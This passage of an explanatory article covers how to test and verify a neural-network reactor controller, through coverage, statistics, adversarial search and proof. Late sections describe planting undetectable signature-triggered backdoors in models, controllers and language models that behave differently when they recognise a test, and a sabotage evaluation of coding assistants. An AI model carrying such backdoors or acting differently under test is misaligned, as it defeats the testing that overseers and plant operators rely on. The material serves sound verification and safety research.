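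A better patch varies every condition of the failed case that the rule doesn't depend on: temperature, time since start-up, the cause of the low flow and the size of the power request. It also includes start-ups at normal flow in which the controller should withdraw, because otherwise the controller could learn never to withdraw during a start-up. The designers then test the controller on similar conditions that the patch left out, such as the pump trip at low power.

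### What a full table can miss

**Dividing lines.** Coverage depends on where the designers divide a continuous variable. In the example, low flow occurred in training only with coolant above 310 °C. If they had drawn the line at 320 °C instead of 300 °C, pump trips at 315 °C would have counted as "cool", and all four cells of the first table would have looked full. Kuhn and colleagues explain that this kind of testing assumes the system behaves the same way for all values within a range. That assumption is hard to justify when nobody knows where the network's thresholds are. Narrower ranges help but require more runs. Covering triples takes at least 2³ = 8 runs with two ranges per variable, and at least 10³ = 1,000 with ten.

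The order of events can also matter. Flow may fall while the coolant is already cool, or the coolant may cool down after flow has fallen. Both sequences fill the same cell, but a controller that receives earlier readings as well as current ones can act differently in each. Kuhn and colleagues caution that covering combinations may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events. A controller's own actions also change the conditions, so a run that starts cool may be hot two minutes later. The designers should therefore count the conditions each run actually visited and record when they occurred.

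The simulator also limits which conditions can be chosen. Tunkle and colleagues' microreactor simulator kept coolant flow constant, so no episode could have included low flow. A simulator can also model a condition wrongly. Engineers usually have the most plant data for normal running, so they can often check the simulator least for the unusual combinations that coverage adds. Randomising uncertain quantities, such as how fast the pumps speed up, protects against this error only if the true value lies within the chosen range.

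Some failures involve a variable that nobody thought to question. Kuhn and colleagues cite the Ariane 5 rocket, which failed in 1996 after a faulty number conversion in its software. A higher horizontal velocity than the earlier Ariane 4 had reached was enough to trigger the fault. Testing pairs or triples of other variables would not have exposed the fault if velocity stayed within Ariane 4's range.

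A test set from the same generator as the training set leaves out the same conditions, however large it is. Beja-Battais and colleagues' networks did well on new runs from the training generator but failed most runs with reversed power orders, which the generator never produced. For the reactor, people who did not build the training simulator should draw up the test conditions, using operating procedures, maintenance records and reports of past incidents. They would have learned from a start-up procedure that the pumps can be running slowly while the coolant is still cold.

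## What a clean test record proves

Suppose the reactor's designers simulate 10,000 complete operating sessions, and the controller never withdraws the rods at low flow. How much this proves depends on how often the fault, if present, would have appeared in those sessions.

### How many clean sessions are enough

Let p be the probability that a single session reveals the fault, so that a session misses it with probability 1 − p. If the sessions are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the odds for the next, these probabilities multiply. The probability that n sessions all miss the fault is:

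(1 − p)ⁿ

If one session in 10,000 enters the disagreement region with a request for more power, and the controller always withdraws the rods there, then p is 0.0001. The probability that the fault never appears in 10,000 sessions is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 37%.

To cut that risk to 5%, the designers solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Statisticians call it the *rule of three*. Here, it means testers need about 30,000 clean sessions. Conversely, after n clean sessions, testers can claim with 95% confidence that p is below 3/n.

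The 95% confidence level means that if p, the probability of failure per session, were 1 in 10,000 or higher, a clean run of 30,000 sessions would happen at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the controller is good enough, because that also depends on how likely a fault was before testing began.

The value of p depends on the test generator as well as the controller, because a session can expose the fault only if it enters the disagreement region. The table gives the probability that every session misses the fault.

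| Sessions that reveal the fault | 10,000 sessions | 30,000 sessions | 1,000,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 5% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 97% | 37% |
| none | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the test generator, like the training simulator, produces low flow only by tripping pumps at full power, the bottom row applies and no number of clean sessions is enough.

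### One failure in a billion hours

Some industries require failures to be far rarer. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, cite the best-known target, fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours for critical systems on civil airliners. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. But by the rule of three, showing that a system meets the target would take 3 × 10⁹ hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

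Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. A system that just met it would run an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten that average to 114 years.

Testing also takes less time when testers can simulate a slow system quickly. For a controller that acts once a minute, like the one in the reactor example, and a simulator that tests each action in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives a test time of about 1,900 years. Running a thousand such simulators in parallel would reduce that to about two years. But Butler and Finelli caution that slower systems usually take longer to compute each action, and that someone also has to judge whether each action was right.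 The result would also apply only to the simulated plant, under the conditions its builders included.

Developers have tried to avoid the long wait by extrapolating from the bugs they fix. Butler and Finelli fitted such a trend to a program whose failure rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as testers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one alone would take hundreds of thousands of years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

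Another idea is to have several teams write the same program and take the majority output. If each of three versions fails once in a million inputs, and they fail independently, two or more fail together only about three times in 10¹² inputs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Majority voting would work especially poorly for three reactor controllers trained in the same simulator, because all three would have the same gap in their training.

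Testing can show that software meets more modest reliability targets. According to Littlewood and Strigini, guidelines for the British nuclear industry at the time did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. Demonstrating that failure rate takes about 30,000 demands without a failure. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also acknowledges the difficulty of demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way.

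### What prior belief adds

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. With *Bayesian* statistics, they can express that knowledge as a *prior*, a description of how plausible each failure rate seems before the test, and then update it with the results.

Littlewood and Strigini first consider an observer with no useful prior knowledge, who treats every failure rate as equally plausible. After t₀ clean hours, this observer's probability of another t clean hours is:

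t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the odds of another 1,000 are even, and the probability of another million is about 0.1%.

A stronger prior raises these figures, but most of the confidence then comes from the prior. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer sees 1,000 clean hours and concludes that there is a 50% chance of another million. The observer had to put that chance at 45.8% before the test, so the test added only about 4 percentage points.

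It therefore matters who supplies the prior and on what evidence. Littlewood and Strigini say that a strong prior must have a scientific foundation. A development method's track record is one candidate, but it gives limited support. If a method has succeeded in all n earlier projects and nothing else is known, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92% after ten successes. This assumes that the new project resembles the earlier ones, and software engineers have no agreed measure of resemblance. The reactor's designers shouldn't base the prior on their own confidence in the controller, because a gap they overlooked in training wouldn't have lowered that confidence. An independent assessor could base a prior on the records of similar controllers, or on a proof that covers some of the conditions.

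Few assessors could honestly state how plausible every possible failure rate is. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only part of that information. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that the method uses the prior that gives the most pessimistic result, out of all those that fit the assessor's partial knowledge.

Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the reactor controller has no fault at all, and says nothing about the other 10%. The claim to test is that the controller fails in at most 1 session in 10,000. The most pessimistic prior puts the whole 10% just above that limit, where the claim is false but a clean record is as likely as possible. After n clean sessions, the probability that the claim is true is at least:

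0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9999ⁿ)

This reaches 95% after about 7,500 sessions. Other levels of prior confidence change the requirement considerably.

| Confidence in no fault before testing | Clean sessions needed for 95% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 29,400 |
| 80% | 15,600 |
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 94% | 1,900 |

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies a variant of this method to self-driving cars. It argues that prior knowledge could help substantially if a car's design gives strong reasons to expect safety before road testing starts. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that the method could reduce the required mileage to a feasible level if confidence is already fairly high.

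The method uses a worst-case prior but does not allow for a poor choice of tests. If the test generator never enters the disagreement region, a faulty controller is certain to pass, so 0.9999ⁿ in the formula becomes 1. The result is then 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 90% for any number of sessions, the same as the assessor's starting probability.

### Testing rare conditions more often

If the designers suspect that cold starts are dangerous, they needn't wait for one to turn up. With *importance sampling*, testers run a rare condition more often than it occurs in use and then give each result a weight to correct for this:

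weight = how often the condition occurs in use / how often it occurs in the test

Suppose cold starts make up 1 in 1,000 sessions in use and the controller breaks the rule in a tenth of them, so the true failure rate is again 1 in 10,000. The designers run 1,000 sessions and make half of them cold starts. Each cold start gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 50 of the 500 cold starts fail, the estimated failure rate is:

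50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0001

This answer is correct, and it is based on 50 observed failures. If sessions were sampled in their ordinary proportions, it would take about 500,000 runs to observe that many failures, and 1,000 runs would most likely produce none.

The saving depends on sampling the right condition. Suppose the controller also fails whenever a particular valve jams at low power, which happens in 1 of every 1,000 sessions in use. The true failure rate is then about 0.0011. If the test sessions never include a jammed valve, the estimate stays at 0.0001, which is too low by a factor of 11. It will also look precise, because it is based on 50 failures.

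Including the jammed valve in the test helps little if it appears very rarely. If it appears in 1 test session in 100,000, a test of 1,000 sessions will miss it 99% of the time. In the remaining 1%, its single failure gets a weight of 0.001/0.00001 = 100 and raises the estimated failure rate to about 10%. The estimates average out to the right answer over many repetitions of the test, but the designers run it only once. They also have to search deliberately to find such conditions in the first place.

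### Estimating failures nobody has observed

Rare outputs are a similar problem for large language models, the programs behind chatbots. A harmful reply that occurs once in ten million conversations will occur about ten times in a hundred million. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) define the task as estimating the probability that a model's output has some checkable property when its inputs come from a stated distribution. They study a simple version with a single token, a word or part of a word, as the output. They note that ordinary sampling nearly always finds zero cases of a sufficiently rare output, so it can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

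Testers can learn more from a clean record by measuring how close each test came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) score each query by how likely it is to draw out the unwanted behaviour. They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it, and extend the line to much larger numbers of queries. For example, if the highest score is typically 4 among 1,000 queries and 6 among 10,000, the line predicts 10 among a million. They acknowledge that forecasts based on only ten scores are sensitive to which queries were in the test.

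*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) targets probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ by breaking the rare event into steps. A one-in-a-million event might consist of three steps, each with a probability of 1 in 100 once the previous one has happened. Testers can estimate each step's probability from a few thousand runs and multiply the results. The paper also proposes a way to score such estimates, since underestimates can hide real failures and overestimates can waste inspectors' time.

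For the reactor, the equivalent measurement would be the gap between the network's scores for "hold" and "withdraw". This gap may give some warning, depending on what the controller has learned. The earlier controller, for example, holds the rods whenever u + (T − 310)/20 is above 1, where u is 1 at low flow. In pump trips with the coolant at 330, 320 and 312 °C, the sum is 2, 1.5 and 1.1. The controller correctly holds the rods each time, but a plot of the sums would show them approaching the threshold as the coolant gets cooler, which could expose the fault before any session fails.

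A controller that holds only while the pump-trip alarm is on would give no such warning. The alarm is on in every pump trip and off in the cold start, with no intermediate values. Littlewood and Strigini similarly say that ordinary software fails because of specific combinations of events rather than too much of some measurable stress. Extrapolation also assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs, so a forecast based on pump trips doesn't cover cold starts even if the line fits perfectly.

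### What driving records support

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. For 95% confidence, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, as the rule of three predicts. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

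Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of self-driving cars would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating that its death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone.

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project and runs driverless taxis, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At the 2013 death rate for human drivers, about three people would have died over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's threshold. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant finding on deaths.

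The record supports much stronger conclusions about more common crashes. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers would have had in the same areas, or about 3 crashes instead of about 58. Crashes with any reported injury were 82% less frequent. Detecting a large improvement in a more common outcome takes far fewer miles than Kalra and Paddock's largest estimates, which were for detecting a small improvement in a very rare one.

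These are the company's own figures, although it publishes the underlying data and its methods have passed peer review. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports an outside analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers. Austin was an exception, with a higher crash rate than human drivers had.

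The record is also limited as evidence about a new controller. Waymo's comparison excludes motorways and includes little or no driving in snow, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caution that the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance. The mileage combines many software releases, so Waymo assesses each new release separately before using it and treats the crash record as a later check on that process.

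Waymo could show a difference in injury rates because its cars drove hundreds of millions of miles in real traffic and some of them crashed. A reactor operator cannot gather evidence this way, because nobody would accept a test programme that needed a few damaged cores to produce a reliable estimate.

### The assumptions behind the figures

All these calculations assume that sessions are independent, that each condition occurs as often in testing as in use (or that testers correct for the difference), that the controller doesn't change, and that someone recognises every failure.

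Repeated sessions may not be independent. If 30,000 simulated sessions consist of 300 starting conditions run 100 times each with almost no variation, they provide about as much evidence as 300 sessions. The rule of three then supports a failure rate below 1 in 100, not below 1 in 10,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to this problem with a model in which a failure can change the probability that the next run fails.

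A failure rate also applies only to a particular mix of conditions. Suppose the risky cold start occurs in 1 in 10,000 test sessions, but the plant's owners later begin shutting the reactor down every weekend, which raises the frequency to 1 in 100. Failures caused by that start become 100 times as common, even though the controller hasn't changed. Testing every combination of conditions doesn't solve this, because it doesn't show how often each combination will occur in use.

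Retraining changes the controller, so the count of clean sessions should normally start again from zero. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* says test evidence must come from the same version of the software. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites recent methods that carry over some evidence from before a change, in one case by assuming that the change was an improvement. For a neural network, that assumption needs its own evidence, because retraining can alter the controller's behaviour in conditions where the designers didn't intend to change it.

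Finally, a person or program has to judge each session. If the judge detects only half of the failures, the designers need 60,000 clean sessions instead of 30,000 for the same confidence. A judge that misses every failure of one kind is worse, because running more sessions won't reveal those failures. For example, a checking program based on the earlier rule that covers only pump trips would pass every withdrawal in a cold start.

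## Searching for conditions that make the controller fail

A search for failures uses the result of each test session to choose the conditions for the next, so it can find a rare fault in far fewer sessions than random testing, which ignores earlier results. Engineers call this *falsification*. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018), it works on much larger systems than mathematical proof does, but it generally can't show that no failure exists.

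### A score for closeness to failure

Software testers call a chosen scenario a *test case*, and whatever decides whether the outcome was correct a *test oracle*. *Gimitest* (2026), which describes a tool for testing trained policies, gives an example of a test case in which a spaceship has to land from an unusual height with little fuel. To steer towards failure, a search also needs a score that ranks passing runs by how close they came to failing.

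For the reactor, the 60% rule is the oracle. The score can be the margin from the rule's formula, which is negative when a run breaks the rule. A simple search starts from a set of conditions, changes one slightly, keeps the change if the margin falls, and repeats.

The table gives the margins for the controller with the learned rule, in one-minute runs where the operators have requested more power.

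| Coolant flow | 330 °C | 320 °C | 312 °C | 305 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 65% | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 61% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 59% | 50 | 50 | 50 | **−1** |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 50 | **−10** |

A search that starts at 80% flow and 330 °C lowers the flow because doing so shrinks the margin from 20 to 5 to 1. At 59% the controller correctly holds the rods, the margin jumps to 50, and the search returns to 61%. Changing the temperature there does not affect the margin. The search therefore stops with a smallest margin of 1 and no sign that cooler coolant matters.

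If the search also accepts changes that leave the margin the same, it will drift between temperatures at 61% flow. Once the temperature is below 310 °C, the next step down in flow exposes the fault. Testers can also fix the flow at 59% and score each run by the gap between the network's outputs for "hold" and "withdraw". As before, this score guides the search towards the fault in the weighted-sum controller, but not in one that relies on the pump-trip alarm.

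*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* uses the task, rather than the controller, to find states worth testing. A program searches for a sequence of actions that completes the task and backs up whenever it runs into trouble. Testers then start the controller near the states where the program had to back up. In a simulated cold start, the program would try withdrawing rods at low flow, break the rule and back up. That would mark the state as worth testing, even though the controller's margins showed no sign of a problem there. The search would find this state only if someone had included a cold start among the starting states.

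### Training a second agent to cause failures

Some failures depend on a sequence of events. *Adaptive stress testing* treats the choice of those events as a separate reinforcement learning problem. A second agent controls what the controller doesn't in the simulation, such as pump trips, sensor errors and the operators' requests. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a loop in which, at each step, the second agent chooses the disturbances, the controller responds, and the simulator returns how likely those disturbances were and whether a failure has occurred.

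The second agent earns more for likely failures than for unlikely ones. Lee and colleagues give the reason: an oncoming car can always swerve into your lane at the last moment, so a search for just any collision will find one that nobody could have avoided. Probabilities multiply along a sequence while rewards add up, so the reward uses logarithms. For disturbances x₁, x₂ and so on, a typical total is:

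ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂) + … − d

Here d is 0 if the session ended in failure, and otherwise measures how far the session stayed from failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) uses the miss distance for this.

Suppose a start-up with slow pumps and a request for more power has a probability of 1 in 2,000, while a pump trip at low power followed by a jammed valve has a probability of 1 in 10 million. If the controller breaks the rule in both cases, the start-up scores ln(1/2,000) = −7.6 and the pump trip scores −16.1, so the second agent learns to produce the start-up.

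Until it has found a failure, the agent depends on d for guidance. If d is the same in every passing session, the agent can improve only the likelihood, so training pushes it towards ordinary sessions, the opposite of what the testers want. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) allows an extra term that distinguishes between passing sessions, but someone who knows the plant has to supply it. The probabilities can also mislead the search. If the designers' model gives slow pumps during start-up a probability of zero, the agent will never choose them.

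Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was then developing. They searched for the most likely near-collisions between two or three simulated aircraft. They also ran a differential version, which simulates an old and a new system side by side and searches for cases where only the new one fails. This version would suit a retrained reactor controller because it concentrates the search on what retraining made worse.

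Lee and colleagues searched a tree of possible event sequences and ran more simulations on the promising branches. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that, for self-driving cars, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning found failures more efficiently than a tree search did, and that the failures it found were more likely to occur.

### Learning from weaker versions of the controller

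Often a run is scored only on whether the controller failed, and nearly every run gets the same score. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem for a simulated humanoid that had learned to stay standing. The humanoid was trained for 300,000 episodes and then fell about once in 110,000, so collecting enough falls to learn a pattern would have taken far more episodes than training did.

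They used records from earlier in training, when the agent fell more often, to train a second network to predict how likely a fall was for a given starting pose and stage of training. To test the finished agent, they drew a batch of random starting poses, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent fell. They did the same for a simulated racing car, with the shape of the track in place of the pose. The table gives the median over five trained agents.

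| | Random testing | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Racing car, episodes to find a crash | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid, episodes to find a fall | 110,000 | 33 |

Even counting the predictor's training time, the search was 27 times faster than random testing for the car and 61 times faster for the humanoid, where it cut testing from three days to little more than an hour.

Rerunning every starting pose that had caused a fall during training took less computation. This typically found a fall in about 10,000 episodes, but one of the five humanoids had learned to handle all of those poses and still had a fault.

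The predictor also helps with importance sampling by identifying which conditions to run more often. Uesato and colleagues used it to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 15,000 episodes, while random testing needed 510,000.

This method depends on the weaker versions failing in ways related to the finished controller's failures. In the reactor example, the predictor would have no records of a cold start at low flow. Uesato and colleagues also drew their starting conditions from the training distribution, so their search could not have produced such a start. The method is very good at finding rare failures within the training conditions, but the reactor's designers would have to widen the range of conditions it generates before it could find a gap in training. The humanoid's predictor gave higher risk estimates to conditions unlike any in its records, which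 would probably help in that wider search.

Directed search may matter more as problems get larger. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) trained adversaries to remove some of an agent's moves in small card games. The adversary had 2.2 times the effect of removing moves at random in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times the effect in a version with 5,531 states.

### Hard tests that a good controller could pass

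An adversary with enough freedom can make any controller fail, for example by stopping every pump and jamming every rod, but testers learn nothing from such a failure. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) addressed this problem in a game where two players collect coins together. An ordinary adversary reduced its partner's reward to zero by collecting no coins. The researchers then restricted the search to adversaries whose strategy would make sense with some partner. One of these cut an agent's reward from 240 to 4.6 by moving counterclockwise. The agent had trained only with itself and had come to rely on both players moving clockwise.

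Another way to rule out impossible tests is to try each one on several controllers. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, score a test by the share of controllers that fail it, but give it 0 if they all fail, since it may be impossible to pass. They trained more than 100 controllers separately for each of four small arcade games. The controllers come from the same learning algorithm with different random seeds, according to *Unlocking the black box*, an account of the research by Simula, the laboratory where Betten works.

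Betten and colleagues used 15 agents to select tests and ran those tests on 20 others. When the candidate tests came from a tool that looks for one agent's failures, selecting them by this score raised the failure rate among the other 20 by 5 to 17 percentage points, depending on the game. Adding more agents to the selecting group helped less and less.

Agents failed the same tests much more often in some games than in others. When one agent failed a test, about 88% of the other agents also failed it in Space Invaders, but only about a quarter did in Breakout. A failure meant losing within ten steps, so the results may not apply to faults that take longer to develop.

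For the reactor, the designers could train ten controllers and look for sessions that some pass and others fail. If seven fail a cold start by withdrawing the rods and three pass by holding them, the session scores 0.7 and goes into the test suite. But if all ten withdraw the rods, the session scores 0 and the method discards it, even though it exposes a fault in every controller. The designers can fix this by adding a hand-written controller that always holds the rods at low flow. That controller passes, so the session now scores 10/11, or 0.91.

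### Adversaries that beat a superhuman Go program

The best-known result of this kind comes from the board game Go. The program KataGo learned by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo.

An untrained adversary loses every game to KataGo, so at first its score was the same whatever it tried. Wang and colleagues therefore started it against early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one each time it began to win. Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. After they added a hand-written rule to prevent this, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

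The researchers then trained a new adversary against the protected version of KataGo. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until just before the capture. The adversary won more than 97% of games even when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. Yet amateurs beat the adversary easily. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from the game records and used it to beat several top programs without a computer's help.

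KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with such rings. The old adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training against the improved program it won 47% of games. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new adversaries against three defences. The first was this one, as used in later versions of KataGo. In the second, an attacker and a defender took turns improving for nine rounds. For the third, the researchers trained a new program with a different kind of neural network.

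| Defence | Positions examined per move | Games the new adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| The same | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different kind of network | 65,536 | 78% |

These adversaries all used some variation of the ring. To a human player, the variations are only subtly different and no harder to defend against, but KataGo didn't apply what it had learned from one to the next. This is the same problem as with patches that teach an exception, on a much larger scale. Another adversary found a new trick that made the December 2023 version give away two stones for nothing.

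The defences did help somewhat. One new attack hardly worked once the program examined more positions, as the fall from 81% to 4% shows, although the ninth adversary from the training rounds still won 42% of games at 65,536 positions. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computation, and they suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. The obstacle is the computation needed to find those attacks, since their attackers used 18 times as much as their defender. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that takes less computation and looks for a varied collection of difficult settings without training an adversary.

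An ordinary start-up procedure is enough to trigger the reactor's fault, with no opponent to set it up. The Go results may still exaggerate the danger for a reactor, because the adversary chose every move to set up KataGo's mistake, and nobody chooses when pumps and valves fail. That is a good reason to include likelihood in the search. But a weakness can go unreported through years of use, as KataGo's ring weakness did.

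### Redwood's attempt to remove a failure completely

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried in 2021 and 2022 to use this kind of search to make a failure almost impossible. It took a language model that continues stories and trained a second model to filter out any continuation in which someone gets hurt. People then searched for injuries that the filter missed, and Redwood trained the filter on what they found. *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the project.

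*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reported that this training made the filter's failures harder to find but did not eliminate them. The time people needed to find an injury that the filter missed rose from about 13 minutes to 26 with a special search tool, and from 20 minutes to 44 without it.

### Faults that no practical search can find

Someone who wants to hide a fault can make the search hopeless. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how a dishonest supplier could do this with a *digital signature*, a code that is easy to check but that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The supplier adds a signature check to the model. If the input contains a valid signature, perhaps spread across the last digits of many sensor readings, the model does what the supplier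 wants. Otherwise, it behaves normally.

Finding an input that triggers the fault is then as hard as forging a signature. If the signature scheme is secure, as cryptographers believe the standard ones are, no feasible amount of testing will reveal the fault. For some simple types of network, Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that even someone who can read all the weights can't tell that a fault is there.

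A learned fault doesn't depend on a secret key. Training doesn't reward a signature check, but it can easily produce a rule based on signals that rose and fell together in training, and the designers can look for such signals in the training log. A learned fault can also cover a wide range of conditions, such as every temperature up to 310 °C. A person could understand and reproduce even the ring weakness in KataGo. The proof that some planted faults are undetectable doesn't apply to learned faults, though they may still be hard to find. If the plant's owners buy the controller from a supplier they don't trust, the proof does apply, and they need control over how the supplier trains and delivers it.

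A search can also miss faults that take a long time to appear. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists as an open question whether researchers can write a policy that misbehaves only after a set number of steps. If a reactor controller went wrong only after a week at low power, a search limited to 48-hour sessions would miss it.

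### Behaviour that depends on being tested

A controller can also behave differently in a test than in the plant without anyone intending it. Suppose the simulator's flow meter reads exactly 48.0% while the pumps run at a constant speed, whereas a real meter flickers between 47.6% and 48.4%. If the controller receives the last few readings as well as the current one, it may learn to hold the rods only when flow is both low and steady. That rule is correct in every simulated session, whatever temperature and power request a search chooses. In the plant the readings are never steady, so the controller may withdraw the rods even when flow is low.

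The designers can add recorded noise from real meters to both training and tests. They can also train a separate program to tell simulated readings from real ones. If it succeeds, the controller could in principle pick up the same difference, and the designers can work out what to fix from the signals the program relied on. Failure is only modest evidence that the controller can't tell the readings apart, since another program might do better.

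Language models that act as agents receive far more clues about their situation than a reactor controller does. UK AISI uses the term *deceptive alignment* for the worst case, in which a model can tell training from use and complies selectively. Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of test transcripts and real ones and asked which were which (*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, 2025). Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human judges. Models have become much more capable since then, so these figures are probably out of date. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence when the model can recognise the test, although recognising it doesn't mean that the model behaves differently.

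In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues looked for sabotage by four advanced models working as coding assistants on safety research, and confirmed no cases. However, two of the models often refused to take part, and a refusal doesn't show what a model would have done if it had accepted.

### What a failed search supports

If a search finds no faults, the value of that result depends on whether the search would have found a fault that was there. The reactor's designers can measure this by planting faults. They could train ten controllers with different narrow rules that depend on temperature, the pump-trip alarm, time since start-up or steady readings, and give them to testers who don't know which controller has which rule. UK AISI recommends a similar approach for language models, in which researchers build misaligned models on purpose and check whether their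 methods detect the problem.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that the real controller has a narrow rule of this sort, and the search finds 90% of such faults. After a search that finds nothing, the chance of a fault is:

0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4%

If a controller has a 20% chance of containing a fault before a search, and the search detects half of such faults, finding nothing lowers the chance to 11%. If the search can't reach the conditions where the fault appears, the chance stays at 20%. Planting ten faults and counting how many the search finds gives only a rough estimate of its detection rate. That estimate is likely to be too high for faults nobody imagined, because people can plant only the kinds they think of.

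Testers should record which conditions the search could change, how it scored a run, how many sessions it used and which planted faults it missed. They should also start a fresh search after every retraining instead of replaying old failures. The KataGo defender that went through nine rounds could beat all eight earlier adversaries, but an adversary trained from a different starting point still won 81% of its games against it at 512 positions per move.

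## Proving the rule for every state of a model

A proof covers every state in a chosen range, including states that no training episode or test has visited. A search tries only a finite number of states, however long it runs, so a state it hasn't tried could still break the rule.

The designers can prove the action rule by examining only the network and showing that no input with flow below 60% makes it output "withdraw". To prove the outcome rule, that the fuel never exceeds its temperature limit, they also need equations for the plant and must calculate every state that the network and the plant can reach together.

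### Checking every input to the network

The weighted-sum controller from earlier holds the rods whenever u + (T − 310)/20 is above 1, where u is 1 at low flow. The specification covers coolant from 20 to 330 °C, so at low flow the sum ranges from 1 + (20 − 310)/20 = −13.5 to 1 + (330 − 310)/20 = 2. Most of that range is below 1, so the controller can break the rule. Solving for T shows that it can do so at any temperature up to 310 °C, so nobody has to think of a cold start or simulate one to find the failure.

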